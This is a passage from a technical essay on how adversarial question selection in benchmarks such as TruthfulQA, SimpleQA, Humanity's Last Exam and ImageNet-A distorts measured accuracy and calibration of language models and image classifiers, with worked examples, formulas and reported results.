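where $p$ is the original probability, $b$ the old base rate and $q$ the new one. Putting in $p = 0.9$, $b = 0.76$ and $q = 0.24$ gives 0.47, the accuracy in the first row of the worked example. In one of their experiments, a neural network that had learned from two equally common categories was right 90.1% of the time when one of them made up only 10% of the test. Correcting its outputs with the true base rates raised this to 94.0%.

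Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent theorem and stressed that it concerns true probabilities, regardless of how a classifier estimates them. The theorem therefore applies to language models as well as to the simpler programs of the time. Even a perfect predictor needs the correction under label shift, when the proportions of the categories change but the cases within each category do not. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates this with the best possible classifier for a simple two-category problem, which is calibrated on the original data but loses its calibration when the proportions change.

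Saerens and colleagues give a method for estimating the new base rate from a classifier's outputs, without knowing which cases belong to which category. In the 1,000-question example, answers with 90% confidence make up 50% of the pool but only 30% of the test. Someone who knew how confidence was distributed among right and wrong answers in the pool could work out from these shares that accuracy on the test is 24%. But the method needs the outputs for the whole test. A language model that answers each question in a separate conversation doesn't have those outputs, so its failure to lower its confidence on the test is not evidence of poor judgement.

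### Where real benchmarks depart from the simple case

TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam all break the assumptions behind these formulas.

| Assumption | TruthfulQA (437 filtered questions) | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target model decides | Holds: GPT-3-175B | Broken: four models | Broken: four or six models |
| The model repeats its answers on the test | Broken: several random samples for selection, one non-random answer for scoring | Broken: models answer afresh | Broken: GPT-4o later got 2.7% right |
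| Only the target model's rightness matters | Broken: consistency matters too | Broken: the other models' answers matter too | Broken: the other models' answers and expert review matter too |
| The pool is fixed | Unclear: no record of rejected questions | Broken: writers replace questions that fail | Broken: writers can revise and resubmit |

The first two departures limit how far the formulas apply. When a model's answers vary between attempts, it can correct some of its earlier errors on the test, so its accuracy falls less. Lin and colleagues increased the difference between selection and testing by turning off the randomness when they scored models. The formulas don't directly give scores for models that took no part in the selection, because the ratio $r$ describes another model's errors. Bowman expects models similar enough to the target to do very poorly as well. He also warns that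 filtering with weak models, as AFLite does, avoids guaranteed scores of zero but can still distort accuracy by an arbitrarily large amount.

The third departure can change AUROC, which stays the same only if the test maker selects among correct answers without regard to anything linked to confidence. Saerens and colleagues state this condition for classifiers, where selection must depend only on a case's category. TruthfulQA's filter violates it by removing only the questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. If GPT-3 was less confident on the questions it answered inconsistently, the filter was more likely to keep its less confident correct answers. SimpleQA probably has a similar bias, because a question that one version of GPT-4 answered correctly could stay in only if another model got it wrong, and the first version was likely less confident on such questions.

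Suppose the test maker in the worked example still keeps 76 right answers, but takes 6% of the right answers given with 90% confidence, 10% of those given with 70% and 28% of those given with 50%, which is 27, 21 and 28 answers. Accuracy is still 24%, and the ECE is 43 points, close to the earlier figure. But AUROC falls from 0.72 to 0.56, not far above chance. A low AUROC on an adversarially collected test may therefore come from the selection as well as from the model.

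Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, uses the invariance of AUROC as a check. If AUROC differs between the original population and the new one, something other than the proportions has changed, which rules out the simple case. Equal values don't prove that the simple case holds. The check requires the model's confidence on the rejected questions too. Tasche also points out that a new base rate does not determine the new probabilities, because many different adjustments match the same average. In the example, an accuracy of 24% fits both the simple case, where the three levels fall to 47%, 19% and 9%, and the modified filter, where they fall to 35%, 19% and 22%. The drop in average accuracy is therefore not enough to correct a calibration curve.

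Medical researchers face a similar limit. *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* notes that they commonly treat AUROC as independent of disease prevalence, which lets them assess new tests in cheap case-control studies, but that a test's performance also varies with the mix of patients.

The fourth departure, a pool that changes during collection, can create a problem that King and Zeng illustrate with liver cancer. Suppose researchers take their cases from a local hospital and their controls from the whole American population. The two groups differ not only in whether they have cancer but also in whether they seek medical care and find the right specialist, so the researchers have unintentionally selected on those traits too. The same can happen when question writers learn what fools a model. A writer whose question doesn't fool the model may move to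 a more obscure topic, add a misleading detail or ask for a longer calculation, and each change may affect the model's confidence differently.

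## When a calibrated model stays calibrated on the chosen questions

A calibrated model looks overconfident on a test of its own errors if it repeats those errors with the same confidence. But models often answer differently when asked again, and some questions look hard enough to lower a model's confidence. How much of a poor calibration score is due to selection therefore depends on why the model got the chosen questions wrong.

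The reason to discount such scores is Bowman's point that, for any model that makes errors, anyone can build a test on which it scores zero. He mainly objected to how researchers cite these results. For example, one paper claimed that language models ignore negation, based on scores on Adversarial NLI, a language-understanding test made of questions that models had failed, but didn't mention how the test was built. Bowman limits his argument to absolute scores and leaves open whether such tests rank models fairly.

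Phan and colleagues don't address Bowman, but their position amounts to a reply. They accept that their filter lowers accuracy, but they say that models should still be calibrated when they perform badly, "recognizing their uncertainty rather than confidently provide incorrect answers". On this view, the filter doesn't excuse overconfidence, because a model that can't answer a question can still report 5% confidence.

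A calibrated model stays calibrated on the chosen questions if it has low confidence in its answers to them, or if it failed them by chance during selection and generates new answers for the test. Bowman's argument applies to calibration if the model keeps making the errors and is as confident in them as in its correct answers.

### Questions that look hard

Suppose a pool has 500 questions on well-known topics and 500 on obscure ones. A model gets 90% of the first group right, with 90% confidence, and 30% of the second group right, with 30% confidence. If a test maker keeps only the obscure questions, accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, but confidence falls with it and the ECE stays at zero.

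A second model has the same accuracy in each group but always states 60% confidence. It is just as well calibrated on the whole pool, yet overconfident by 30 points on the obscure questions. The reply is therefore correct only if the model is calibrated within each group that the test maker might pick. Computer scientists call this stronger property multicalibration.

The test maker also has to choose questions by topic alone. FACTS Parametric used obscure topics but then filtered the questions by model errors. A model can recognize that a topic is obscure, but it can't tell which of two equally obscure questions other models got wrong.

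Refusals on SimpleQA suggest that models recognise some hard questions. Wei and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35.0% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined almost none. Sonnet answered fewer questions correctly overall (28.9% against 38.2%) but a larger share of those it attempted (44.5% against 38.0%), so it probably declined many that it would have got wrong. Similarly, o1-mini declined 28.5% of the questions, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI suggests that its o1 models may recognise when they don't know an answer by reasoning at length before they respond.

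This recognition was far from complete. Claude 3 Haiku declined three-quarters of the questions and still got about 79% of the rest wrong.

### Errors that come from chance

Most of the systems Bowman discussed in 2021 were classifiers that always gave the same output for the same input. Such a classifier repeats its errors, so it scores zero on a test made of them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that language models instead give different answers to the same question. Some of their errors are chance errors, which appear on some attempts and not on others.

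Consider a model that has a fixed success rate $p$ on each question and always states that rate as its confidence. A test maker applies a simplified version of SimpleQA's rule, asking this one model four independent times and keeping the question if at least one answer is wrong. All four answers are right with probability $p^4$, so

$$P(\text{question is kept}) = 1 - p^4$$

The table shows what happens to a pool of 30,000 questions, divided equally between success rates of 90%, 50% and 10%.

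| Success rate and confidence | Questions in pool | Chance of being kept | Questions on test | Accuracy when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 34.39% | 3,439 | 90% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 93.75% | 9,375 | 50% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 99.99% | 9,999 | 10% |
| All | 30,000 | 76.04% | 22,813 | 38.5% |

Accuracy falls from 50% to 38.5% because selection removes most of the easy questions. The easy questions that remain are no harder than before. A question with a 90% success rate got onto the test because the model happened to miss it, and the model still has a 90% chance of answering it correctly next time. Mean confidence also falls to 38.5%, and the ECE stays at zero.

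The same holds for any rule that looks only at earlier attempts, however strict it is. Suppose the test maker asks once and keeps only the questions that the model gets wrong. That leaves 1,000, 5,000 and 9,000 questions from the three groups. The model was wrong on all of them, but when asked again it gets 28.7% right, which is also its mean confidence. This is regression to the mean: a group chosen for a bad result usually does better the next time, because some of the bad result was luck. The general formula, with a bar for an average over the pool, is

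$$\text{accuracy when asked again} = \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{1-\bar{p}}$$

Wang calls the numerator prediction variance, the part of the variation in a model's scores that comes from giving different answers to the same question. In the example it is 0.143, and dividing by the original error rate of 0.5 gives 0.287. A test maker who measured prediction variance on the pool could use the formula to calculate how much of a model's failure was temporary.

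The model has to answer the chosen questions again before its calibration is measured. Under the SimpleQA-style rule, the four attempts used to choose the questions were right only 34.2% of the time on the questions that were kept. Scoring those attempts would make the model look overconfident by about four points, even though it is perfectly calibrated on new answers.

AUROC still falls here, from 0.86 on the pool to 0.82 on the test. The reverse happens when a model repeats its answers and the test maker keeps a random share of the questions it answered correctly. In that case, AUROC stays the same but calibration gets much worse.

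This protection requires the model's confidence to match its success rate on every question, not just on average over groups of questions. If the model gets a question right half the time, it also has to report 50% whether the answer it has just given is right or wrong.

### Errors that the model repeats

A second model has the same confidence on the same 30,000 questions but gives the same answer every time it is asked. Of the 10,000 questions on which it is 90% confident, it always gets the same 9,000 right and the same 1,000 wrong. In the other two groups, it always gets 5,000 and 9,000 wrong. Its accuracy on the pool is again 50%, and its calibration is perfect. One answer to each question would not be enough to tell the two models apart.

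The model's four answers to each question are now either all right or all wrong, so the test maker keeps exactly the 15,000 questions that the model always gets wrong. Accuracy on the test is zero, so the ECE equals the mean confidence, 28.7%.

Real models make both kinds of error. The middle row of this table assumes that half the questions at each confidence level behave like the first model's and half like the second's. The figures are rounded.

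| Errors in the pool | Accuracy on test | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance errors only | 38.5% | 38.5% | 0 points |
| Half and half | 23.2% | 34.6% | 11.4 points |
| Lasting errors only | 0% | 28.7% | 28.7 points |

If all the errors are lasting ones, Bowman's argument applies in full. The model could not have reported low confidence on those 1,000 questions, as the reply says it should have, because nothing about them distinguished them from the 9,000 it answered correctly with the same confidence.

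Lasting errors do this much damage only if the model gives them with as much confidence as its right answers. The 9,000 errors with 10% confidence add little to the ECE because that confidence is already close to their accuracy of zero. A model may also score zero on a question by giving a different wrong answer on each attempt. Unlike a lasting error, this variation is a sign of the model's uncertainty.

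Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well several confidence signals separate right answers from lasting errors and from inconsistent ones. They took each model's most likely answer to trivia and science questions, then randomly sampled 15 more answers to each question. They counted an error as lasting if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, token probability had an AUROC of 0.82 for inconsistent errors but only 0.63 for lasting ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.63, respectively.

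A signal based on how much the answers varied did worst, with an AUROC of 0.46 on lasting errors. That is nearly true by definition, because answers that never vary look as certain as possible to such a signal. The other two results are more informative because they show that lasting errors closely resemble right answers but can still be partly distinguished from them. A model could therefore in principle do somewhat better than the one in the example.

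Other papers also report high-confidence errors. *HACK* (2025) found that between 9% and 43% of false answers to questions the model could answer correctly in other circumstances came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that existing methods for reducing false answers did little against confident ones. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls false answers given with high confidence "delusions" and reports that the confidence persists when someone asks the model to reconsider.

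### How much model error is lasting

The share of lasting errors depends on the model and the task. On the simple factual questions that Tan and colleagues used, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many lasting errors, or slightly more, so lasting errors made up a larger share of the total. This matters for adversarial collection because test makers usually choose strong models as targets. However, Tan and colleagues sampled with fairly low randomness, which makes answers more repetitive and probably raised the number of lasting errors.

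*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used more randomness and more attempts, with 53 participants in a graduate computer science course asking OpenAI models each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results. That answer was wrong in 48% of those results. On 28% of the questions, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 found it confidently wrong, compared with 14% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

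Ding shuffled the options and found that some of GPT-4.1 mini's agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. An error can therefore persist with one exact prompt but disappear when the wording or order changes. A test maker who uses the same prompt to choose questions and to score models will see more repeated errors than one who varies it.

Reasoning before answering makes a model's errors rarer but more likely to repeat. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so each could be compared with itself. Each model answered every question eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. This table gives the results for the larger model (32 billion parameters) on three of the five question sets.

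| Question set | Format | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Open answer | 10% | 19% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Open answer | 30% | 49% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Four options | 61% | 74% |

The chance rose in all ten comparisons between the two settings. But reasoning also cut the average share of problems on which the model was right less than half the time, from 37% to 14%. A strict filter would thus select fewer questions that a reasoning model fails, but the model would be more likely to repeat its answers on those questions. GPQA questions have three wrong options, so random wrong answers would match a third of the time, and the GPQA figures therefore overstate a model's tendency to repeat particular errors.

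*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. The paper splits each model's error into bias, the tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, the inconsistency between attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, variance made up a larger share of the error as the models reasoned for longer. On a given question, that share was also higher among the longer attempts than the shorter ones, although accuracy was similar.

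Althoubi compared models with reasoning switched on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared shorter and longer reasoning in models that were already using it. Hägele and colleagues also varied the example questions in the prompt for their multiple-choice tests, which is a separate source of inconsistency. Within the Qwen3 family, they found that larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

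These results suggest that lasting errors are a bigger problem when a strong model recalls a short fact than when it works through a long problem. If so, SimpleQA would be more exposed to them than the mathematics in Humanity's Last Exam. This conclusion is tentative because none of the four studies measured lasting errors on either benchmark's rejected questions.

In Wang's comparisons between pairs of models, variation between attempts was typically larger than variation between questions. This result is useful for deciding how many times to run a test. It doesn't show that most of a single model's errors are due to chance, because a paired comparison cancels out whatever the two models have in common, including the questions that both always get wrong.

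### The calibration results on SimpleQA

On SimpleQA, stated confidence exceeded accuracy for all four models that Wei and colleagues plotted (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini). For o1-preview, how often the model gave the same answer when asked a question repeatedly roughly matched its accuracy. Accuracy rose with both stated confidence and answer frequency for every model.

The o1-preview result is evidence against blaming its overconfidence entirely on selection, because both measurements used the same questions and one came out roughly calibrated. The variation in o1-preview's answers contained information about which ones to doubt, and its stated confidence didn't fully reflect that information. To that extent, the reply from Phan and colleagues is fair, at least for this model.

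But the result doesn't show that o1-preview's errors were chance errors. Answer frequency is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, which equals the success rate only when that answer is right. Suppose a target model has questions on which it gives its most common answer 90% of the time, and that answer is right for 90% of them. Under the simplified four-attempt rule, a question passes with probability 34% if the common answer is right and almost 100% if it is wrong. Accuracy at that frequency would fall from 90% to about 76%. At 60% frequency, it would fall only from 60% to about 57%, and at 100% frequency, only errors would remain. Even a model with perfectly calibrated answer frequency should therefore look overconfident at the top of the scale if its own errors determined which questions were kept.

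o1-preview may have escaped this because it was probably not one of the four models that the question writers consulted. Tan and colleagues found that lasting errors vary a lot between models. On only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a lasting error did Llama-3.1-70B consistently make the same one. Matching replies by their text may also have helped, since two differently worded versions of one answer could count separately, which lowers the measured frequency and makes a model look less overconfident.

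Nakkiran and colleagues ran a broader test that included SimpleQA. On its questions too, models with only their initial training were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many of the versions trained as assistants were overconfident. Both groups answered the same questions, so the difference came from training. SimpleQA's question selection therefore doesn't make every model look overconfident, at least among models that weren't used to select the questions.

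A model can't generate and tally 100 answers before replying to a user, so it needs another way to estimate how much its answers would vary. Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether this is possible by training small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. On school mathematics problems, models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated. Prediction was harder when the model reasoned step by step, because it usually lacked the information to predict its final answer before working through the steps.

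They expect TruthfulQA to behave differently, although they didn't test it. Their theory predicts calibration only on questions that resemble a model's training data as a whole, and they don't think TruthfulQA's questions do. TruthfulQA also targets falsehoods that models learn from their training text, and these errors are likely to persist.

### Asking again on Humanity's Last Exam

The target models scored above zero on Humanity's Last Exam partly because of regression to the mean, but the effect was small. The four that Phan and colleagues scored got between 2.7% and 8.0%, while the model with only chance errors in the earlier example would have got 28.7% on questions it had already failed once. Some of the target models' correct answers may not be recoveries from earlier failures, because the rule for multiple-choice questions allowed one model to answer correctly.

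The scoring method may have kept the recovery low. Phan and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which makes a model more likely to give the same answer again. o1, which didn't allow this, scored highest of the four, though it was also the strongest model. Even so, scores this low mean the models had little chance of answering most of these questions correctly. Bad luck during selection explains very little of their failure, and a calibrated model would have needed an average confidence of only a few percent.

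Whether the models could have predicted this depends on how difficult the questions appeared. Many are plainly specialised, such as the one about a small bone in a hummingbird's tail, and it is reasonable to expect low confidence on those. But the instructions to reviewers allowed questions below graduate level as long as the models got them wrong, along with a handful of riddles and questions about films and television. An easy-looking question that six leading models got wrong shows little sign of its difficulty, and high confidence would be reasonable for a model that is usually right on similar questions.

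## Filtered and unfiltered questions compared, for the target model and for others

Most models scored on an adversarially collected benchmark were not used to select its questions. Selection lowers such a model's accuracy only to the extent that it tends to fail the same questions as the target model. Suppose a target model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the test maker keeps those 200. A second model also answers 800 of the 1,000 correctly. If its errors are independent of the target's, it will miss about 20% of the kept questions and score about 80%, as it did on all 1,000. If 120 of its 200 errors are on the kept questions, it will score 40%.

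### From shared errors to a test score

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this overlap. If the two models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)}\sqrt{e_2(1-e_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that unrelated errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Dividing the total by $e_1$ gives the second model's error rate on the questions the target missed. When both models have the same error rate $e$, the second model's accuracy on the test simplifies to $(1-e)(1-\rho)$.

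The table applies this to the 200-question example. Its last column assumes that the second model gives 80% confidence on every question, which makes it perfectly calibrated on the pool.

| Correlation of errors | Shared errors | Second model's accuracy on test | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80% | 0 points |
| 0.25 | 80 | 60% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 120 | 40% | 40 points |
| 0.75 | 160 | 20% | 60 points |
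| 1 | 200 | 0% | 80 points |

Filtering can lower the score of a model much stronger than the target only so far, because that model doesn't make enough errors to fill the test. If the second model missed only 50 of the 1,000 questions, it would score 75% even if all 50 were on the test.

Shared errors always lower accuracy, but they don't always harm calibration. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are on familiar topics, where each model is right 95% of the time, and half are on obscure ones, where each is right 65% of the time. Within each half, the two models' errors are unrelated. The target then gets 25 familiar questions and 175 obscure ones wrong, and the second model answers about 69% of these 200 correctly. If the second model reports 95% confidence on familiar topics and 65% on obscure ones, its mean confidence on the 200 questions is also about 69%, so it stays calibrated. The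 damage to another model's calibration therefore comes from shared errors that its own confidence doesn't reflect.

### How often recent models fail together

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation between models' errors for 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged whether fixed claims were true, and an error meant accepting a false claim. Adjusted for some models' tendency to say yes too often, the correlation between two models averaged 0.25. In the 200-question example, the second model would then score 60%, halfway between its score with no effect and the 40% of the more severe case. This is only a rough guide to SimpleQA or Humanity's Last Exam, since judging a claim is a different task from producing an answer.

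A filter may hurt the target's close relatives more than unrelated models. Gorbett and colleagues have some evidence on this, but it comes from probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) rather than from the models' answers. With one type of probe, errors correlated at 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. If errors in the models' answers had the same correlations, a relative of the target would score 51% in the example and an unrelated model 59%.

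Other studies measure something different, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the published answers of 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

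These percentages don't measure how often the second model fails when the first one does, since two models could agree on every question they both miss and still rarely miss the same question. The percentages do help explain why models fail together. If errors on hard questions were random guesses, two models would seldom give the same wrong answer. An attractive wrong answer that several models give is also likely to be a lasting error, and lasting errors are the ones that harm calibration.

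The two measures clearly differ in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). When models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The best single model was right on 90.5%, so some other model had the right answer on about five in six of its errors.

A filter that requires a whole panel of models to fail, like the one for exact-match questions in Humanity's Last Exam, keeps fewer questions than a single-model filter, but its effect carries over better to new models. This is because the questions a panel misses are mostly hard for models in general, while many of a single model's mistakes are particular to that model. Suppose that every model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in half of a pool and a 30% chance for each question in the other half, and that models'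 errors are otherwise unrelated. A new model would score 60% on the whole pool, 37.5% on the questions that one target model missed, and 30% on those that six target models all missed, because six models almost never all miss an easy question.

### TruthfulQA's two batches

TruthfulQA offers the most direct comparison on a factual benchmark, although its models are now outdated. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3-175B, the target, and 13 other models on 437 questions that had passed the filter and 380 that they had not tried on the target beforehand. They report each model's average truth score on all 817 questions and on the 380 unfiltered ones, and the filtered scores below are calculated from these two averages. A truth score is a human rating between 0 and 1, shown here as a percentage.

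| Model | 380 unfiltered questions | 437 filtered questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-175B (target) | 28.4% | 14.4% | −14.0 points |
| GPT-3-6.7B | 25.8% | 21.7% | −4.1 points |
| GPT-3-1.3B | 31.6% | 30.3% | −1.3 points |
| GPT-3-350M | 37.8% | 28.8% | −9.0 points |
| GPT-J-6B | 28.7% | 23.8% | −4.9 points |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 37.0% | 38.3% | +1.3 points |
| GPT-2-1.5B | 29.8% | 28.9% | −0.9 points |
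| UnifiedQA-2.8B | 37.5% | 39.6% | +2.1 points |

The filter halved the target model's score. The other 13 models, including six smaller ones not in the table, lost 2.5 points on average. Each difference has a standard error of about three points, so most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The nine-point drop for the smallest GPT-3 model may also be due to chance, since it is the largest of 13 differences and the score of the next size up hardly changed.

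The two batches may also differ in ways unrelated to the filter. Lin and colleagues had already learned about GPT-3's weaknesses when they wrote the unfiltered questions, which probably made those questions harder for GPT-3 than ones written without that knowledge. If so, the 14-point difference understates the filter's effect on the target model.

Changing the prompt removed much of the effect even for the target model, so a good part of what the filter caught was specific to that model under one prompt. The target's score above comes from the same trivia prompt as the filter, but Lin and colleagues also tested the target, GPT-3-175B, in five other ways. With no prompt, it scored 7.5 points lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones. The gap was 4.9 to 6.0 points with prompts that imitated a chat, a blog post or a conspiracy theorist, and only 1.7 points with a prompt that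 told the model to avoid common myths and to decline to answer unless certain.

The filter also affected the paper's best-known finding, that larger models were less truthful. On all 817 questions, GPT-3-175B scored lower than GPT-3-6.7B (20.9% against 23.6%). On the unfiltered questions alone, GPT-3-175B scored slightly higher, so the drop from 6.7B to 175B came from the filtered questions. The rest of the trend doesn't depend on the filter. GPT-3-350M scored higher than both of those models on the unfiltered questions, and truthfulness also fell overall with size among the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which weren't used to select the questions.

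Lin and colleagues didn't report how well calibrated these models were on either batch, but the odds formula for selection allows a rough estimate. If the unfiltered questions are representative of the pool, the filter multiplied the target's odds of a truthful answer by about 0.42 and GPT-J's by about 0.78. If both models were calibrated on the pool, filtering would lower the accuracy of answers given at 70% confidence to about 50% for the target and 64% for GPT-J, leaving them overconfident by about 20 and 6 points.

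Models shared errors on TruthfulQA, with or without filtering. Lin and colleagues took the largest model from each of four families and counted how many were truthful on each question. All four failed to answer truthfully on 26.2% of the questions, compared with the 19.0% their separate scores would predict if their errors were unrelated. All four were truthful on 4.2%, compared with a predicted 0.9%. These counts imply an average correlation of about 0.17 between the models' errors, somewhat below the figure Gorbett and colleagues found for much newer models on a different task.

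Two further experiments tested whether models failed because of odd wording. In the first, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words of a question to make an ordinary question of the same form. When asked where fortune cookies originated, GPT-3-175B answered China, which the answer key marks as false. When asked about chocolate chip cookies, it correctly answered the United States. On these control questions, truthfulness rose with model size in every family, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-J models did well. In the second, models scored about the same on automatic paraphrases of the original questions as on the originals.

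So the target model's errors on TruthfulQA mostly persisted when the questions were reworded and disappeared when the misconception was removed. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned the falsehoods from its training text, and it explains how a model could do badly on the benchmark and well on nearly identical questions. But the control questions don't measure the effect of the filter, because they ask about different things than the originals do, and because Lin and colleagues derived them from the whole benchmark, not just the filtered half.

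### Eighteen models as filters

TruthfulQA had one target model, but *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, which Bowman co-wrote, used each of 18 models in turn as the target and tested all 18 on each resulting set of questions. The models were BERT-era language classifiers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

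The experiments used a version of the AFLite algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Train the target model on a small part of the training data, and use it to turn every example into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers on these lists, each on a different random part of the data.
3. Delete every test question that at least 75% of the simple classifiers answer correctly.
4. Repeat until few examples are left to delete.

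The filter removes questions that are easy given the target's internal representation of them, without using the target's final answers. Fully trained versions of all 18 models then answered the remaining questions.

Filtering with stronger target models made the tests harder for nearly all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where random guessing would give about 33%. The drop was smaller on the two common-sense sets, where most models stayed well above chance. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the target became stronger, possibly because filtering removes the questions the target answers easily, which aren't always the ones a weak model answers easily.

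Filtering also changed the ranking of the models, and the new ranking depended on the target model used for filtering. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters left all the models within about ten points of each other, so a few questions could move a model several places. The ranking was more stable on the common-sense datasets, where models that did well on the full data still tended to rank higher. The disputed labels among the remaining questions may have added to the instability.

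Filtering most hurt models built from the same pretrained model as the filter. On questions filtered with their own base model, all of them dropped several places in the ranking except the weakest, which stayed at the bottom. The filter used a separately trained copy, so the models dropped because of what they had in common with that copy, not because they repeated its exact answers.

The same paper found similar signs in tests that people had written against a live model. For the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, writers had tried to fool the model RoBERTa-Large. On those rounds, most of the 18 models scored near chance, the largest DeBERTa models scored higher, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance. A model with no relevant knowledge would score at chance, so RoBERTa-Large's lower score shows that its particular mistakes influenced which questions were selected. However,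 only two of the 18 models had served as targets for such tests, and the paper draws no firm conclusion from these results.

None of these experiments measured calibration, but they show that how much a filter affects models other than the target depends on its strength. A weak or single-prompt filter like TruthfulQA's may barely lower other models' scores, while a strong filter can lower the scores of a whole generation of models and still lower those of the target's closest copies more.

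### Calibration on filtered images

An early measurement of calibration error itself on filtered data comes from image recognition. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs of animals and everyday objects in 200 categories, as a harder counterpart to the standard ImageNet test. They downloaded labelled photographs from the web and ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50, a common network. They discarded a photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence.

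Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed this filter. The researchers then limited how often any one confusion could appear, which left 1,452 photographs, from which they picked 80 clear ones by hand. People could still recognise an estimated 90% of the final images.

The difficulty carried over to networks that had taken no part in the selection. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% right on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 categories. On ImageNet-A they did far worse:

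| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

DenseNet-121 has a different design from ResNet-50 but did no better than a fresh copy of the target. DeiT-base, which uses the transformer design common in language models, missed more than 70% of the images. If errors had been unrelated, all these networks would have scored about 90%. The photographs came from different websites than the standard test images, which may explain some of the drop. But the target had recognised some crop, or come close, in 89% of the dragonfly photographs, so the source alone can't explain scores near zero.

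Such strong transfer isn't guaranteed elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues note that filtered language examples of the time transferred less reliably, and that even GPT-1, a weaker model than BERT, sometimes got examples right that BERT got wrong. They suggest a difference in method, with language filters usually removing only the easiest examples and theirs keeping only the hardest.

*Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) reports calibration errors on ImageNet-A for five networks. One was trained only on ImageNet. The other four were first trained on about a billion Instagram images, and one of them has the same architecture as the ImageNet-only network.

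| Network | Standard ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | RMS calibration error on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 79.3% | 10.2% | 54.5 points |
| Instagram, same design | 82.2% | 45.4% | 26.8 points |
| Instagram, larger | 84.2% | 53.1% | 22.8 points |
| Instagram, larger still | 85.1% | 58.1% | 19.0 points |
| Instagram, largest | 85.4% | 61.0% | 17.6 points |

The standard accuracies are for all 1,000 ImageNet categories, so they are lower than they would be for the 200 categories in ImageNet-A.

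The first two networks in the table differ by only three points on the standard test. On the filtered images, they differ by 35 points in accuracy, and one has twice the calibration error of the other. Differences in accuracy alone could explain most of this pattern. A model's mean confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its RMS calibration error, so mean confidence was at most 65% for the first network and at most 79% for the last. If the true values were close to these limits, confidence rose by about 14 points from the first network to the last, while accuracy rose by 51.

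Orhan doesn't report calibration error for the same networks on standard images, so the table doesn't show directly how much the filter added. But accuracy limits overconfidence, since a classifier that is right on 90% of standard photographs can't be overconfident by more than ten points on average. A network that wasn't the target had an error of 54.5 points on ImageNet-A, well beyond that limit.

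### SimpleQA and ordinary question sets

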